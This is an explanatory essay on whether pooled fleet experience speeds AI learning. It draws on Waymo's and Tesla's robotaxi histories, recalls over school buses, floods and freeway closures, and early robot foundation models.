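Human drivers can handle dangers they have never met. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles, so driving Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would take more than 450 such lifetimes. Each driver meets only a tiny fraction of the dangers that occur in that distance, yet American drivers have only about one death per 92 million miles. They know from the rest of life that a ball rolling into the road may have a child behind it. An AI model that has learned about children and balls from text and video could start with similar knowledge.

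Hutter's formula leaves this ability out because his program only memorises. He suggests that the analysis might still roughly apply to a learner that groups similar situations, if each group counts as one kind. A better learner would form broader groups and so have fewer kinds to meet. But Hutter points out that the groups would probably change as the learner gathered more data, which could alter how quickly its errors fall.

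Broad rules can also be rare. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses a learner that acquires reusable rules, some much rarer than others. The number of rules it learns grows as a power of the amount of data, and it classifies an example reliably only if it knows every rule the example uses. If its known rules account for 99% of all rule uses, it will lack at least one rule in about 7.7% of situations that require eight independently drawn rules.

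Rules can be combined, so a learner with 100 rules could in principle handle 161,700 different combinations of three, most of which it would never have met in training. Good generalization can therefore greatly reduce the number of rare cases a learner gets wrong, but not eliminate them. Safety then depends on whether the remaining errors are harmless, such as stopping unnecessarily, or fatal. A system that recognises when it is unsure can often slow down or ask for help, although a surgeon in the middle of an operation has fewer safe ways to stop.

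### What more machines cannot speed up

A larger fleet mainly saves calendar time, since the cars still have to drive the same total number of miles. If the cars drive equally far and meet different situations, 4,000 of them gather as much experience in one day as a single car gathers in about 11 years. The saving is smaller when results take a long time to appear. A thousand surgeons can operate on a thousand patients in a day, but if an implant tends to fail after five years, they will have to wait five years to find out.

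Extra machines also help little with events that affect all of them at once. If a power cut turns off every traffic light in a city, 4,000 cars there will all record the same power cut. They may learn a lot about different junctions, but little about how the next power cut will differ. A fleet spread over 50 cities would meet local power cuts about 50 times as often. But it would gain little advance experience of a national failure of satellite navigation, because the first one would affect every city on the same day.

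The world also changes while the machines are learning. New vehicles appear, road layouts change, and people start to behave differently around robots. Suppose experience more than two years old is no longer useful. After two years, a fleet of constant size would lose old lessons as fast as it gained new ones, so its unseen share would stop falling. With *a* at 1.5, the company would need eight times as many cars to halve that steady share, or a model that needed less experience to learn each change.

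## Why did robotaxis take more than a decade when every car runs the same software?

A robotaxi company already does most of what the argument from copying assumes. All its cars run the same driving software, and the company collects data from them and sends each improved version of the software to the whole fleet. Yet Waymo, the leading American company, took eleven years to open a driverless service to the public, and that service initially covered only part of one metropolitan area.

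Most of the time robotaxis took went into *T*, the effort of learning to drive the first time, rather than *s*, the adjustment to each new city. This does not refute the argument from copying, which allows for a long first round of learning, but it counts against the hope that a fleet could make *T* short by pooling its experience.

### From the first prototypes to a public service

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel that he had a perfect drive around Palo Alto in a Waymo car in about 2014. He thought at the time that the technology was very close to ready.

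| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts the project |
| 2018 | 10 million miles on public roads, nearly all with a person ready to take over |
| January 2020 | 20 million miles, still mostly with a person ready to take over |
| October 2020 | A public service with nobody at the wheel opens in part of the Phoenix area |
| End of 2024 | About 50 million driverless miles |
| June 2026 | More than 270 million driverless miles |

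Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the first 10 million miles took ten years and the next 10 million took one. Waymo reported the latest total in September 2026.

Forecasts put the arrival of robotaxis much earlier. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use its self-driving cars within five years. In April 2019, Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million cars on the road the next year that needed no human supervision. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had doubted such forecasts for over two years, discussed Musk's prediction on his blog. Texas's first official count, published in May 2026, listed 42 Tesla robotaxis and 577 Waymos, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026).

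### How a fleet learns

Waymo gathers its cars' data and trains shared models on it, as Cursor does with its users' coding sessions, so it avoids the problem of merging separately trained weights. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describe the process:

1. The cars record their driving, and a model called the Critic searches the recordings for mistakes and awkward behaviour. Riders and local residents also report problems.
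2. Waymo extracts the relevant data, and other models label it.
3. Waymo generates better ways for the car to have behaved and retrains the driving models on them.
4. The new version drives in a simulator, where the Critic checks that it has fixed the problem.
5. If the new version passes a safety review, Waymo releases it to the cars.

In Waymo's simulator, other cars react when the robotaxi brakes or swerves, so the driving model can learn by trial and error. Replaying recordings wouldn't be enough, because the surrounding traffic would move the same way whatever the robotaxi did. Waymo does this trial-and-error training with models too big to run in a car, then distils them into smaller ones that can.

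A lesson can pass through these steps quickly. In 2023, Waymo said very heavy fog had caused a temporary problem in one San Francisco neighbourhood. A software version released shortly afterwards handled the same fog in tests. Waymo's cars were meeting an emergency vehicle with its lights or siren on about once every 100 miles, or hundreds of times a day, so they had plenty of examples to learn from.

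Some problems appear only in large fleets. *Lab vs. Life* describes a group of Waymos that crowded into a parking lot at night and kept honking at one another. A single test car could have driven for years without revealing that fault.

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 was more serious. Waymo had already dealt with broken traffic lights during storms in early 2023. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes how the cars correctly treated dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm before proceeding. With signals out across a third of the city, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars stalled at junctions with their hazard lights on. Waymo had taught its cars to cross a dark junction but had not prepared for so many of them needing help at once.

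### Tesla's ten billion supervised miles

If a shortage of driving data were the main problem, Tesla should have overtaken Waymo long ago. Its customers can use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives the car while the owner watches the road and takes over if necessary. Tesla counted 1.74 million active subscriptions in October 2026, including outright purchases, according to *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* (Lambert, 2026).

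By May 2026, these cars had driven more than 10 billion supervised miles. The Chinese news site 新浪汽车 (Sina Auto, 2026) noted that Musk had said Tesla needed roughly that much data for safe unsupervised driving. By late April, the cars were covering about 29 million miles a day, enough to match Waymo's entire driverless mileage in under ten days.

Even so, Tesla had only about 20 active driverless cars around the time it passed this milestone, compared with roughly 3,000 Waymos, according to Electrek (2026). Tesla's driverless total then grew quickly, from 380,000 miles in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) to a million by early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*).

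Tesla drove 558,000 driverless miles in its best week in October. Waymo had averaged 3.9 million a week in the spring, according to Lambert (2026) in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. On 2 December, Tesla announced a total of 10 million robotaxi miles but did not say how many were supervised. Kothari reported that a tracker using public and crowd-sourced data listed more than 1,300 vehicles in Tesla's fleet by then.

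Supervised miles may be less useful partly because the owner prevents many of the situations a driverless car has to handle. Suppose a Tesla edges too far into a junction and its owner brakes. The recording shows that the owner was unhappy, but not whether the car would have stopped by itself or how it would have got out of the way. Waymo argues that people resolve such situations without noticing, and that no amount of supervised driving can replace driverless experience.

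Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, since driverless experience is its main advantage. The comparison is also imperfect because Tesla uses only cameras, while Waymo adds radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Tesla's slow start may therefore be partly due to its sensors, but that start still shows that billions of pooled miles are not enough by themselves.

Tesla's driverless record is also too short to show much about its safety. In July, Tesla's head of AI said that its 380,000 driverless miles had included no notable incidents. By the rule of three, the true rate of such incidents could still be as high as 3/380,000, or about 790 per 100 million miles. Even if every injury counted as notable, Tesla's injury rate could therefore be ten times the human rate of 77 per 100 million miles. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026),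 published in November, interprets federal crash reports as showing that Tesla's robotaxi crashes were rising faster than its mileage, though the newsletter is a persistent critic of the company.

### What caused the delay?

Karpathy attributes the delay to a "march of nines" in reliability. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there.

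It would be surprising if data alone let each nine of reliability take the same amount of work. In the earlier example with *a* at 1.5, cutting the unseen share tenfold takes a thousand times as much data, so a fleet of fixed size would need a thousand times as long for each nine as for the one before. If Karpathy is right, larger fleets, better simulators and better learning methods must have made up most of the difference.

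Robotaxis still meet unusual situations often enough to need human help. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car in California about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or roughly once every 200 miles, in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Over the same period, reported collisions of any severity fell from about 10 to 6 per million miles. The cars evidently became safer but no more independent, although expansion into harder areas could have hidden some improvement.

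Rare situations cannot explain the whole delay. Waymo opened its Phoenix service after little more than 20 million test miles, far too few to encounter every danger. It could do this because it chose an area with wide roads and dry weather, and because its cars could stop and request help.

Weak learning methods probably added more delay. Google began three years before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. Its early system used separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. More data could improve each model, but engineers still had to decide how the models worked together. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes a gradual move to fewer, larger models.

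These larger models can also draw on knowledge from outside driving. Waymo trained one with the help of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. If a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane, this model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route, even if no Waymo has met a burning vehicle before. This increases *h*, the chance of handling a new situation correctly. Engineers in 2010 had no such models. But better methods arrived at the same time as more cars and more money, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone how much each contributed.

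Sensors seem to have mattered less. Electrek's *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver, targets 1M weekly rides* reports that Waymo's latest equipment has 42% fewer sensors than the previous generation. It should cost under $20,000 per car, less than half as much as before. But even at $40,000 per car, equipping 3,000 cars would cost $120 million, less than 1% of the $16 billion that Waymo raised in early 2026. Earlier sensors probably limited where Waymo could operate more than how many cars it could equip, because its previous fleet was mainly suited to warm weather.

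Waymo opened to the public without statistical proof that its cars caused no more deaths than human drivers. It reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million driverless miles almost six years later, in mid-2026. Injuries are much more frequent than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes less driving. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities, and 95% fewer with serious injuries.

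Semafor attributes Waymo's long commercial rollout to Google's caution about how the public might react to an accident. It also cites a 2017 RAND report that found that releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, compared with waiting for much better ones. But a company that releases cars this early gets blamed for every crash they cause and gets little credit for those they prevent. *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* similarly argues that few people notice a decline in drunk driving, but everyone notices when a rogue car disrupts their morning.

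A single crash can set back a whole robotaxi fleet, as happened to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging, and Cruise halted driverless service across the country. Because all its cars shared the fault, Cruise had to update the software in 950 of them. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

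Regulation helps explain why Cruise's California service ended, but it explains the industry's slow start less well. Some American states allowed driverless cars long before companies could run many of them. Most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states, but it had only 42 registered in Texas almost a year after launching there. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former adviser to the federal highway safety agency recalls pleading with the Senate in 2016 to regulate AI in vehicles, without success.

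Money had more influence on which companies survived than on how soon the first one succeeded. General Motors gave up on Cruise, whereas Google could pay for Waymo through years without significant revenue. A lack of money therefore cannot easily explain why Google needed eleven years.

### The feedback loop in "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this history to argue that AI will spread slowly through work where mistakes can cause serious harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe a feedback loop in which better software lets cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data for improving the software. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, went through the same kind of loop in a few hours by playing against itself. They say self-driving took more than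 two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

Some simple arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a company starts with *M*₀ driverless miles and dares to multiply its total by *g* in each round. The number of rounds it needs to reach *M* miles is

rounds = log(*M*/*M*₀) / log(*g*)

Going from 100,000 miles to 100 million takes three rounds of tenfold growth or ten rounds of doubling. Pooling what the cars learn lets every car benefit from each round, but it does not make a large jump in fleet size any safer.

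Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar loops in much other work. They argue that even in booking travel or serving customers, mistakes do too much harm for agents to learn simply by making them on the job. They add that much knowledge inside organisations is unwritten, so some loops may have to run separately in each organisation.

One reply is that driving demands unusual reliability, so it is a poor guide to other jobs. Vance argues in *Humans are very reliable agents* that most tests of machine learning measure average performance, whereas a self-driving car has to match human drivers' worst-case performance. The best models get about 99.9% of answers right on a standard test of recognizing handwritten digits, but a driver who made a dangerous mistake in one of every thousand decisions would probably crash within a day.

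In his interview with Patel, Karpathy said that important software also has to be very reliable, because one error can expose millions of people's private data. Patel described the common view that driving is different because people make a driving mistake only about once every 400,000 miles, or seven years. A coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to go that long without a mistake.

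Each view is right about a different kind of software. Cursor can release a new coding model every five hours because programmers usually see its suggestions before using them, and a bad suggestion wastes only a little time. This counts against extending Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to all work outside the laboratory. Their argument applies much better to surgery or running a chemical plant, where a mistake can do irreversible harm before anyone notices it.

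### How much of the decade would recur today?

Companies that started after Google have mostly needed less time, but not dramatically less. The Chinese company Baidu began working on self-driving cars in 2013, and by 2022 it was charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. Pony.ai, founded in late 2016, reached a similar stage in China in 2023. Both had deep learning almost from the start, Google's example to follow, and the support of city governments. But the American company Zoox, founded in 2014, did not open a driverless service to the public until 2025, perhaps partly because it also designed its own vehicle.

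All these companies began before today's general-purpose models existed. Tesla and newer companies such as Wayve and Waabi are now developing *end-to-end* systems, in which one network turns sensor readings directly into steering and braking. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice-president, told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo instead runs a separate check on every path its driving model generates. Axios points out that high safety standards favour the company with the longest record, and that rapid advances in AI could still make a faster approach possible.

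Tesla's recent growth is the best evidence that the later stages can go faster. Its driverless total rose from 380,000 miles to a million in about six weeks, whereas Waymo's has roughly tripled each year since the end of 2024. But small totals are easier to multiply, and Tesla had years of supervised driving to learn from before it removed the supervisors. Its growth therefore doesn't show how fast a company starting in 2026 with no cars or data could go.

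A newcomer could probably skip most of the years Google spent building separate models by hand, since it could start with a model that already recognises pedestrians, traffic cones and fires. The gradual expansion would be harder to avoid. At Waymo's recent pace, going from 100,000 driverless miles to 100 million would take a little over six years. A company that tripled its total every six months could do it in just over three years, if no crash like Cruise's stopped it.

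## Does each new city cost a robotaxi fleet less to learn than the last?

Waymo's record suggests that each new city takes a robotaxi fleet less time to learn than the last, although part of the speedup comes from things other than learning. The time between Waymo's first driverless trips in a city and its opening to the public there has fallen from about three years to a few months.

| City | First driverless trips | Public opening | Time between |
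|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix area | Autumn 2017 | October 2020 | 3 years |
| San Francisco | March 2022 | June 2024 | 27 months |
| Los Angeles | Early 2023 | November 2024 | About 20 months |
| Austin | March 2024 | March 2025 | 12 months |
| Miami | November 2025 | January 2026 | 2 months |
| Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | Winter 2025–26 | February 2026 | Under 4 months |

Waymo opened in Atlanta in June 2025, after Austin and before Miami, and by September 2026 it served 14 cities. The date of the first test in a city would be a poor starting point for this comparison. Google was testing cars in Austin in 2015, a decade before the public could ride in them there, but this was to develop the technology rather than to prepare a service.

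The early gaps include time that had little to do with learning the city. When Waymo first took the drivers out of its cars near Phoenix, its software was still learning to drive, so much of those three years belongs to *T* rather than *s*. In San Francisco, Waymo also had to wait until August 2023 for California's permission to charge for driverless rides throughout the city. Texas and Florida had fewer requirements. The openings also differ, since the dates for San Francisco and Los Angeles are when Waymo dropped its waiting lists, whereas in Miami and the next four cities it began by inviting riders in batches.

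### How Waymo prepares for a new city

Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready*, published in November 2025 when driverless driving began in Miami, describes how the company prepares its software for a new city. Waymo compares the software's driving there with a baseline it already trusts to find which local features cause trouble, and engineers refine the software where necessary. The new version then goes through Waymo's usual testing and release, so a correction made for Miami also reaches the cars in Phoenix. Waymo wrote that these local nuances were "becoming fewer with every city".

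If learned skill can be copied across a fleet, each new city should take less learning than the last. The company says this is happening, but it says so in an announcement meant to win over riders and city officials, and it gives no count of the nuances in any city. A stronger test would compare the fifth city with the tenth on the number of local corrections, or on the test miles driven before driverless service.

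Waymo also had far more resources by then. A recall in May 2025 covered 1,212 cars running software from before November 2024, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). By November 2026 the fleet had 4,488 cars, and Waymo had raised billions of dollars and trained other companies to run its depots. If ten engineers take ten months to adapt the software to a city, a hundred might do it in one month, even with just as much to learn. The reason for a faster launch makes little difference to how long a city has to wait, but the extra resources weaken the claim that *s* itself has shrunk.

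A newer company's record suggests that Waymo's accumulated skill matters. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber, after 16 crashes in four months in Dallas. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) quotes the regulator's description of "excessive assertiveness and insufficient capability". Waymo had just opened in the same city. One investigation is weak evidence, since NHTSA was also investigating Waymo, but it does show that Dallas is hard enough to cause trouble for some robotaxis.

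### The faults that followed

If *s* were still large, Waymo's worst failures should come from conditions peculiar to individual cities. Four sets of failures since the autumn of 2025 allow a rough check. One occurred during the San Francisco power cut, and the other three led to recalls. Because Waymo owns every car, a recall means reporting a safety defect to NHTSA and then changing the software or its limits remotely.

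| Fault | Cars recalled | First known case | What Waymo changed in every car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | New software by 17 November 2025 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | New software by 29 June 2026 |
| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Limits on where and when cars drive, the same day |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | No freeway driving from November 2026 |

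#### The San Francisco power cut

*Remote assistance* means that a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice while the car keeps driving itself. The main problem during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 was that requests from the cars overwhelmed the remote assistance staff. The cars still handled most junctions well. According to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), Waymo said its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark traffic signals.

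Requests that are normally rare can overwhelm the staff during a power cut. As a rough calculation, suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis that average 10 miles an hour and need help once every 200 miles, about the rate in California in 2026. Staff then receive 50 requests an hour. If, during a power cut, each car reaches a junction where the traffic lights are out every five minutes and requests confirmation at one in ten of them, the number rises to 1,200 an hour.

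The power cut in San Francisco was rare, but it revealed a weakness that could have caused the same problem in any city where Waymo had many cars and few remote staff. Waymo promised a software update for the whole fleet.

Identical cars can also stop together without bad weather or a power outage. In April 2026, a system malfunction left more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, The Next Web reported.

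#### School buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arms are out, and wait until it has finished loading. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly drove on too soon.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of public buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and drove the car past it to get out of the way. The feature had not caused this problem before, so an update to one part of the software made the fleet worse at something it could already do.

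Waymo noticed the first case of the flaw on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and it did so over 12 days in November. On 2 December, it decided to issue a formal recall. It linked 12 citations and no collisions to the flaw.

Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the violations continued after Waymo told the Austin school district on 5 November that the updates were in place. The district counted five by 20 November, though some of those cars may not yet have received the correction. In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours of tests with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to the district's transport director,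 and the total had reached 24 by mid-January.

The August release probably wasn't the only cause. The district's November letter listed 19 incidents, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the flaw. The transport director also said some cars had not stopped for the bus at all, whereas the flaw made cars stop and then leave too early. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the correction, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

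At least one violation involved a human mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes what happened on 12 January. A Waymo with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed before an agent wrongly answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed.

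Correcting the August flaw could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and waiting would have been legal. Remote assistance is supposed to cover cases the software can't handle alone, but it also lets one person who misreads a video image overrule a correct decision. That risk exists wherever Waymo relies on the same staff and prompts.

The weakness was general, not specific to Austin. A Waymo had also passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta in September 2025. Austin's school district was unusually able to detect violations, and so helped expose the problem, because all 519 of its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. The situation was not rare, since school buses are on the road every school day.

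Human drivers illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the cameras arrived. They drive many more miles in the city than Waymo does, so these totals don't show whether a human driver or a Waymo is more likely to pass a bus illegally.

#### Flooded roads and storms

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the software slowed the car without stopping it. The flood swept the car away, and nobody was hurt (The Washington Times, 2026).

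This is the best case for saying that Waymo learned something from a new city. Waymo had opened in San Antonio only two months earlier, and sudden floods are a much bigger danger there than in San Francisco. But the rare flood exposed a general weakness rather than a lack of knowledge about San Antonio. A car that detects deep water should stop in any city, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in both generations of Waymo's system that could appear on any faster road.

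Waymo's response shows how quickly a fleet can use a single experience. On the day of the accident, Waymo changed the maps and weather limits for all 3,791 cars to keep them away from faster roads that were likely to flood. But this only restricted where the cars could go, and Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

Waymo also suspended its entire Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026, ahead of heavy storms and the highest tides of the year. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) quotes the company citing the forecasts and public safety advice. The pause is weak evidence of a missing skill, because the city had asked residents to avoid nonessential travel and many careful human drivers would have stayed at home too. It does show that a robotaxi service can be unavailable when some people most need transport.

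#### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. Waymo restricted freeway driving, improved the cars' information about closures, and then lifted the restrictions. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way.

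According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and at other times gave too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard, so it treated the closed lane as the safer choice. Waymo took its cars off freeways again and updated the software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow down when it detected a possible one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

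The same kind of failure happened again in the autumn. The federal filing for the next recall, number 26E086, lists eight cases between 1 October and 6 November. According to the filing, as quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed.

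Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, describes the two incidents that California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited when it barred driverless Waymos from all the state's freeways on 11 November. Three Waymos had entered a closure on US 101 on 5 November, and the next day another had tried to pass police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The ban became public on 17 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It filed the recall on 19 November, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported at the end of the month that it still had no final remedy.

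Waymo's cars had driven for years in Phoenix, its oldest market, but they had learned on city streets, so the freeways there were partly a new site. Freeway traffic moves faster, stopping is more dangerous, and a closure can stretch for miles. Counting only cities therefore understates how many new places Waymo has had to learn. Moving from streets to freeways within Phoenix seems to have caused more trouble than moving from Phoenix's streets to Miami's.

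But the problem occurred in more than one region, and construction zones are common. Like the school-bus failures, it was a general weakness, although Waymo discovered it only after opening freeways to the public.

### Mistakes in familiar situations

School buses and traffic cones do not fit the long-tail objection very well, because Waymo's cars had met huge numbers of both. The failure rate in the earlier calculation counted only situations of a kind the fleet had never seen. A fuller version adds mistakes in familiar ones:

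failure rate = *U* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *U*) × *e*

*U* is the unseen share, *h* is the chance of handling a new kind of situation correctly, and *e* is the error rate in familiar kinds. If one situation in 10,000 is new and the car handles 90% of new ones correctly, new situations cause one failure per 100,000 situations. If the car also makes a mistake in one of every 50,000 familiar situations, familiar situations cause about twice as many failures as new ones.

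A larger fleet lowers *U* by driving more. It lowers *e* only if someone notices the mistakes and corrects them without causing others. In both the school-bus and the construction-zone failures, two of the software's sensible aims conflicted, such as staying behind the bus and not blocking it. The number of possible conflicts grows quickly as engineers add more aims. Ten aims can conflict in 45 pairs, and twenty in 190.

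One could reasonably count these failures as part of the long tail, since a conflict nobody has met before is a new kind of situation. The tail would then be much longer than a list of objects on the road would suggest.

### One flaw in every car, one update for every car

According to the recall reports, 100% of the affected cars had the defect, because they all ran copies of the same software. A human driver may correctly read a lane closure that the driver ahead misread, but identical software approaching the same cones from the same direction will often repeat the mistake. That probably explains why the freeway failures came in groups, with five in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. Seven cars entering closed lanes on the same day may therefore reveal only one or two separate faults.

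Human drivers' faults don't usually spread this way, and neither do the lessons they learn. In Austin, camera fines reduced repeat offences one driver at a time, whereas Waymo could send the school-bus correction to every car in 12 days.

Sending an update takes much less time than working out what to change. In the school-bus case, 44 days passed between the first known violation and the first corrected cars. In the first freeway recall, the delay was 66 days. Waymo spent those weeks noticing that separate incidents had a common cause, finding it, and writing and testing a correction. It also released the school-bus correction gradually, which limits the damage if an update contains a new flaw, as the August release did.

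A large fleet does help reveal such flaws. Waymo linked the school-bus flaw to 12 citations across 3,067 cars in about seven weeks. At the same rate, a test fleet of 100 cars would have averaged about 0.4 citations in that time and could easily have had none. In Austin, the public therefore discovered the fault along with the company.

Restrictions spread faster than skills because they are simpler. Waymo could bar every car from flood-prone roads within hours, and later from freeways, without solving either problem. A fleet can therefore stay fairly safe while its software still lacks a skill, as long as passengers can do without the trips it doesn't offer.

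### How much do these failures weigh against fewer injuries?

Waymo's published crash comparisons improved over the same period. In November 2025, it said its cars had been in 11 times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, or about 91% fewer. The figure was 92% for the 170.7 million driverless miles driven through December 2025, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, and 95% by September 2026. These are the company's own comparisons, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for its cars to be as dangerous as human drivers in the places they cover.

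The figures also suggest that the new cities did not make the service much more dangerous, though a moderate problem there could have only a small effect on the average. If new cities accounted for a tenth of the miles and had twice the crash rate of the old ones, the overall rate would be only 10% higher than without them. Separate figures for each city's first year would be more informative.

The failures barely affect these comparisons because few of them injured anyone. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus flaw or the autumn freeway cases, and the car lost in the flood was empty. There were 11 freeway cases between 1 October and 9 November, when Waymo was providing more than half a million passenger trips a week on surface streets, or fewer than one case for every 250,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip was higher, because most trips never use a freeway.

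A collision-free record in construction zones would also be too short to be reassuring. The two freeway recalls list 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones. If none caused a collision, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 3/24, or about one collision in every eight entries. The real uncertainty is greater, because cars that followed the same route on the same day were not independent tests. The injury comparison provides little evidence about cars moving at freeway speed among people working on foot, because most of its miles come from surface streets.

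Other incidents involved collisions. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The other recall of 19 November followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions but then briefly lost sight of the officer when its view was blocked. Waymo had finished updating its cars by 6 November. Drivers in every American city regularly encounter traffic officers, as they do school buses.

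## Does data pooled from many robots carry over to new places?

Data pooled from many robots helps a robot work in places it has never seen, but in 2026 the data is rarely enough for dependable work there. In their developers' own tests, leading general-purpose systems completed about half to four-fifths of household tasks in unfamiliar rooms.

Robotaxis have a simpler version of this problem. A company's cars have nearly the same body and all do one job, so a new city mainly changes their surroundings. A household or factory robot can meet four kinds of novelty:

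- A new room changes what the cameras show, but usually not how to pick something up.
- A new object may need a different grip.
- A new task needs a different series of movements.
- A new embodiment, or physical form, changes which motor commands produce a given movement.

### What a robot model takes in and puts out

A *robot foundation model* is one large network that can control robots in many tasks. It takes in camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and usually the position of the robot's arms. It outputs a short stretch of movement, then repeats the process with new images.

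Most such models are *vision-language-action models*. Developers start with a model that already interprets pictures and text, then add a part that generates movements. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes one, π0.7, which combines a 4-billion-weight language model from Google with an 860-million-weight movement module.

Developers usually train these models by imitation. A person operates a robot by remote control, and training adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the person's movements. Recording these movements is expensive. *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) points out that a real robot has to be able to carry out every movement, and that each failure may damage something.

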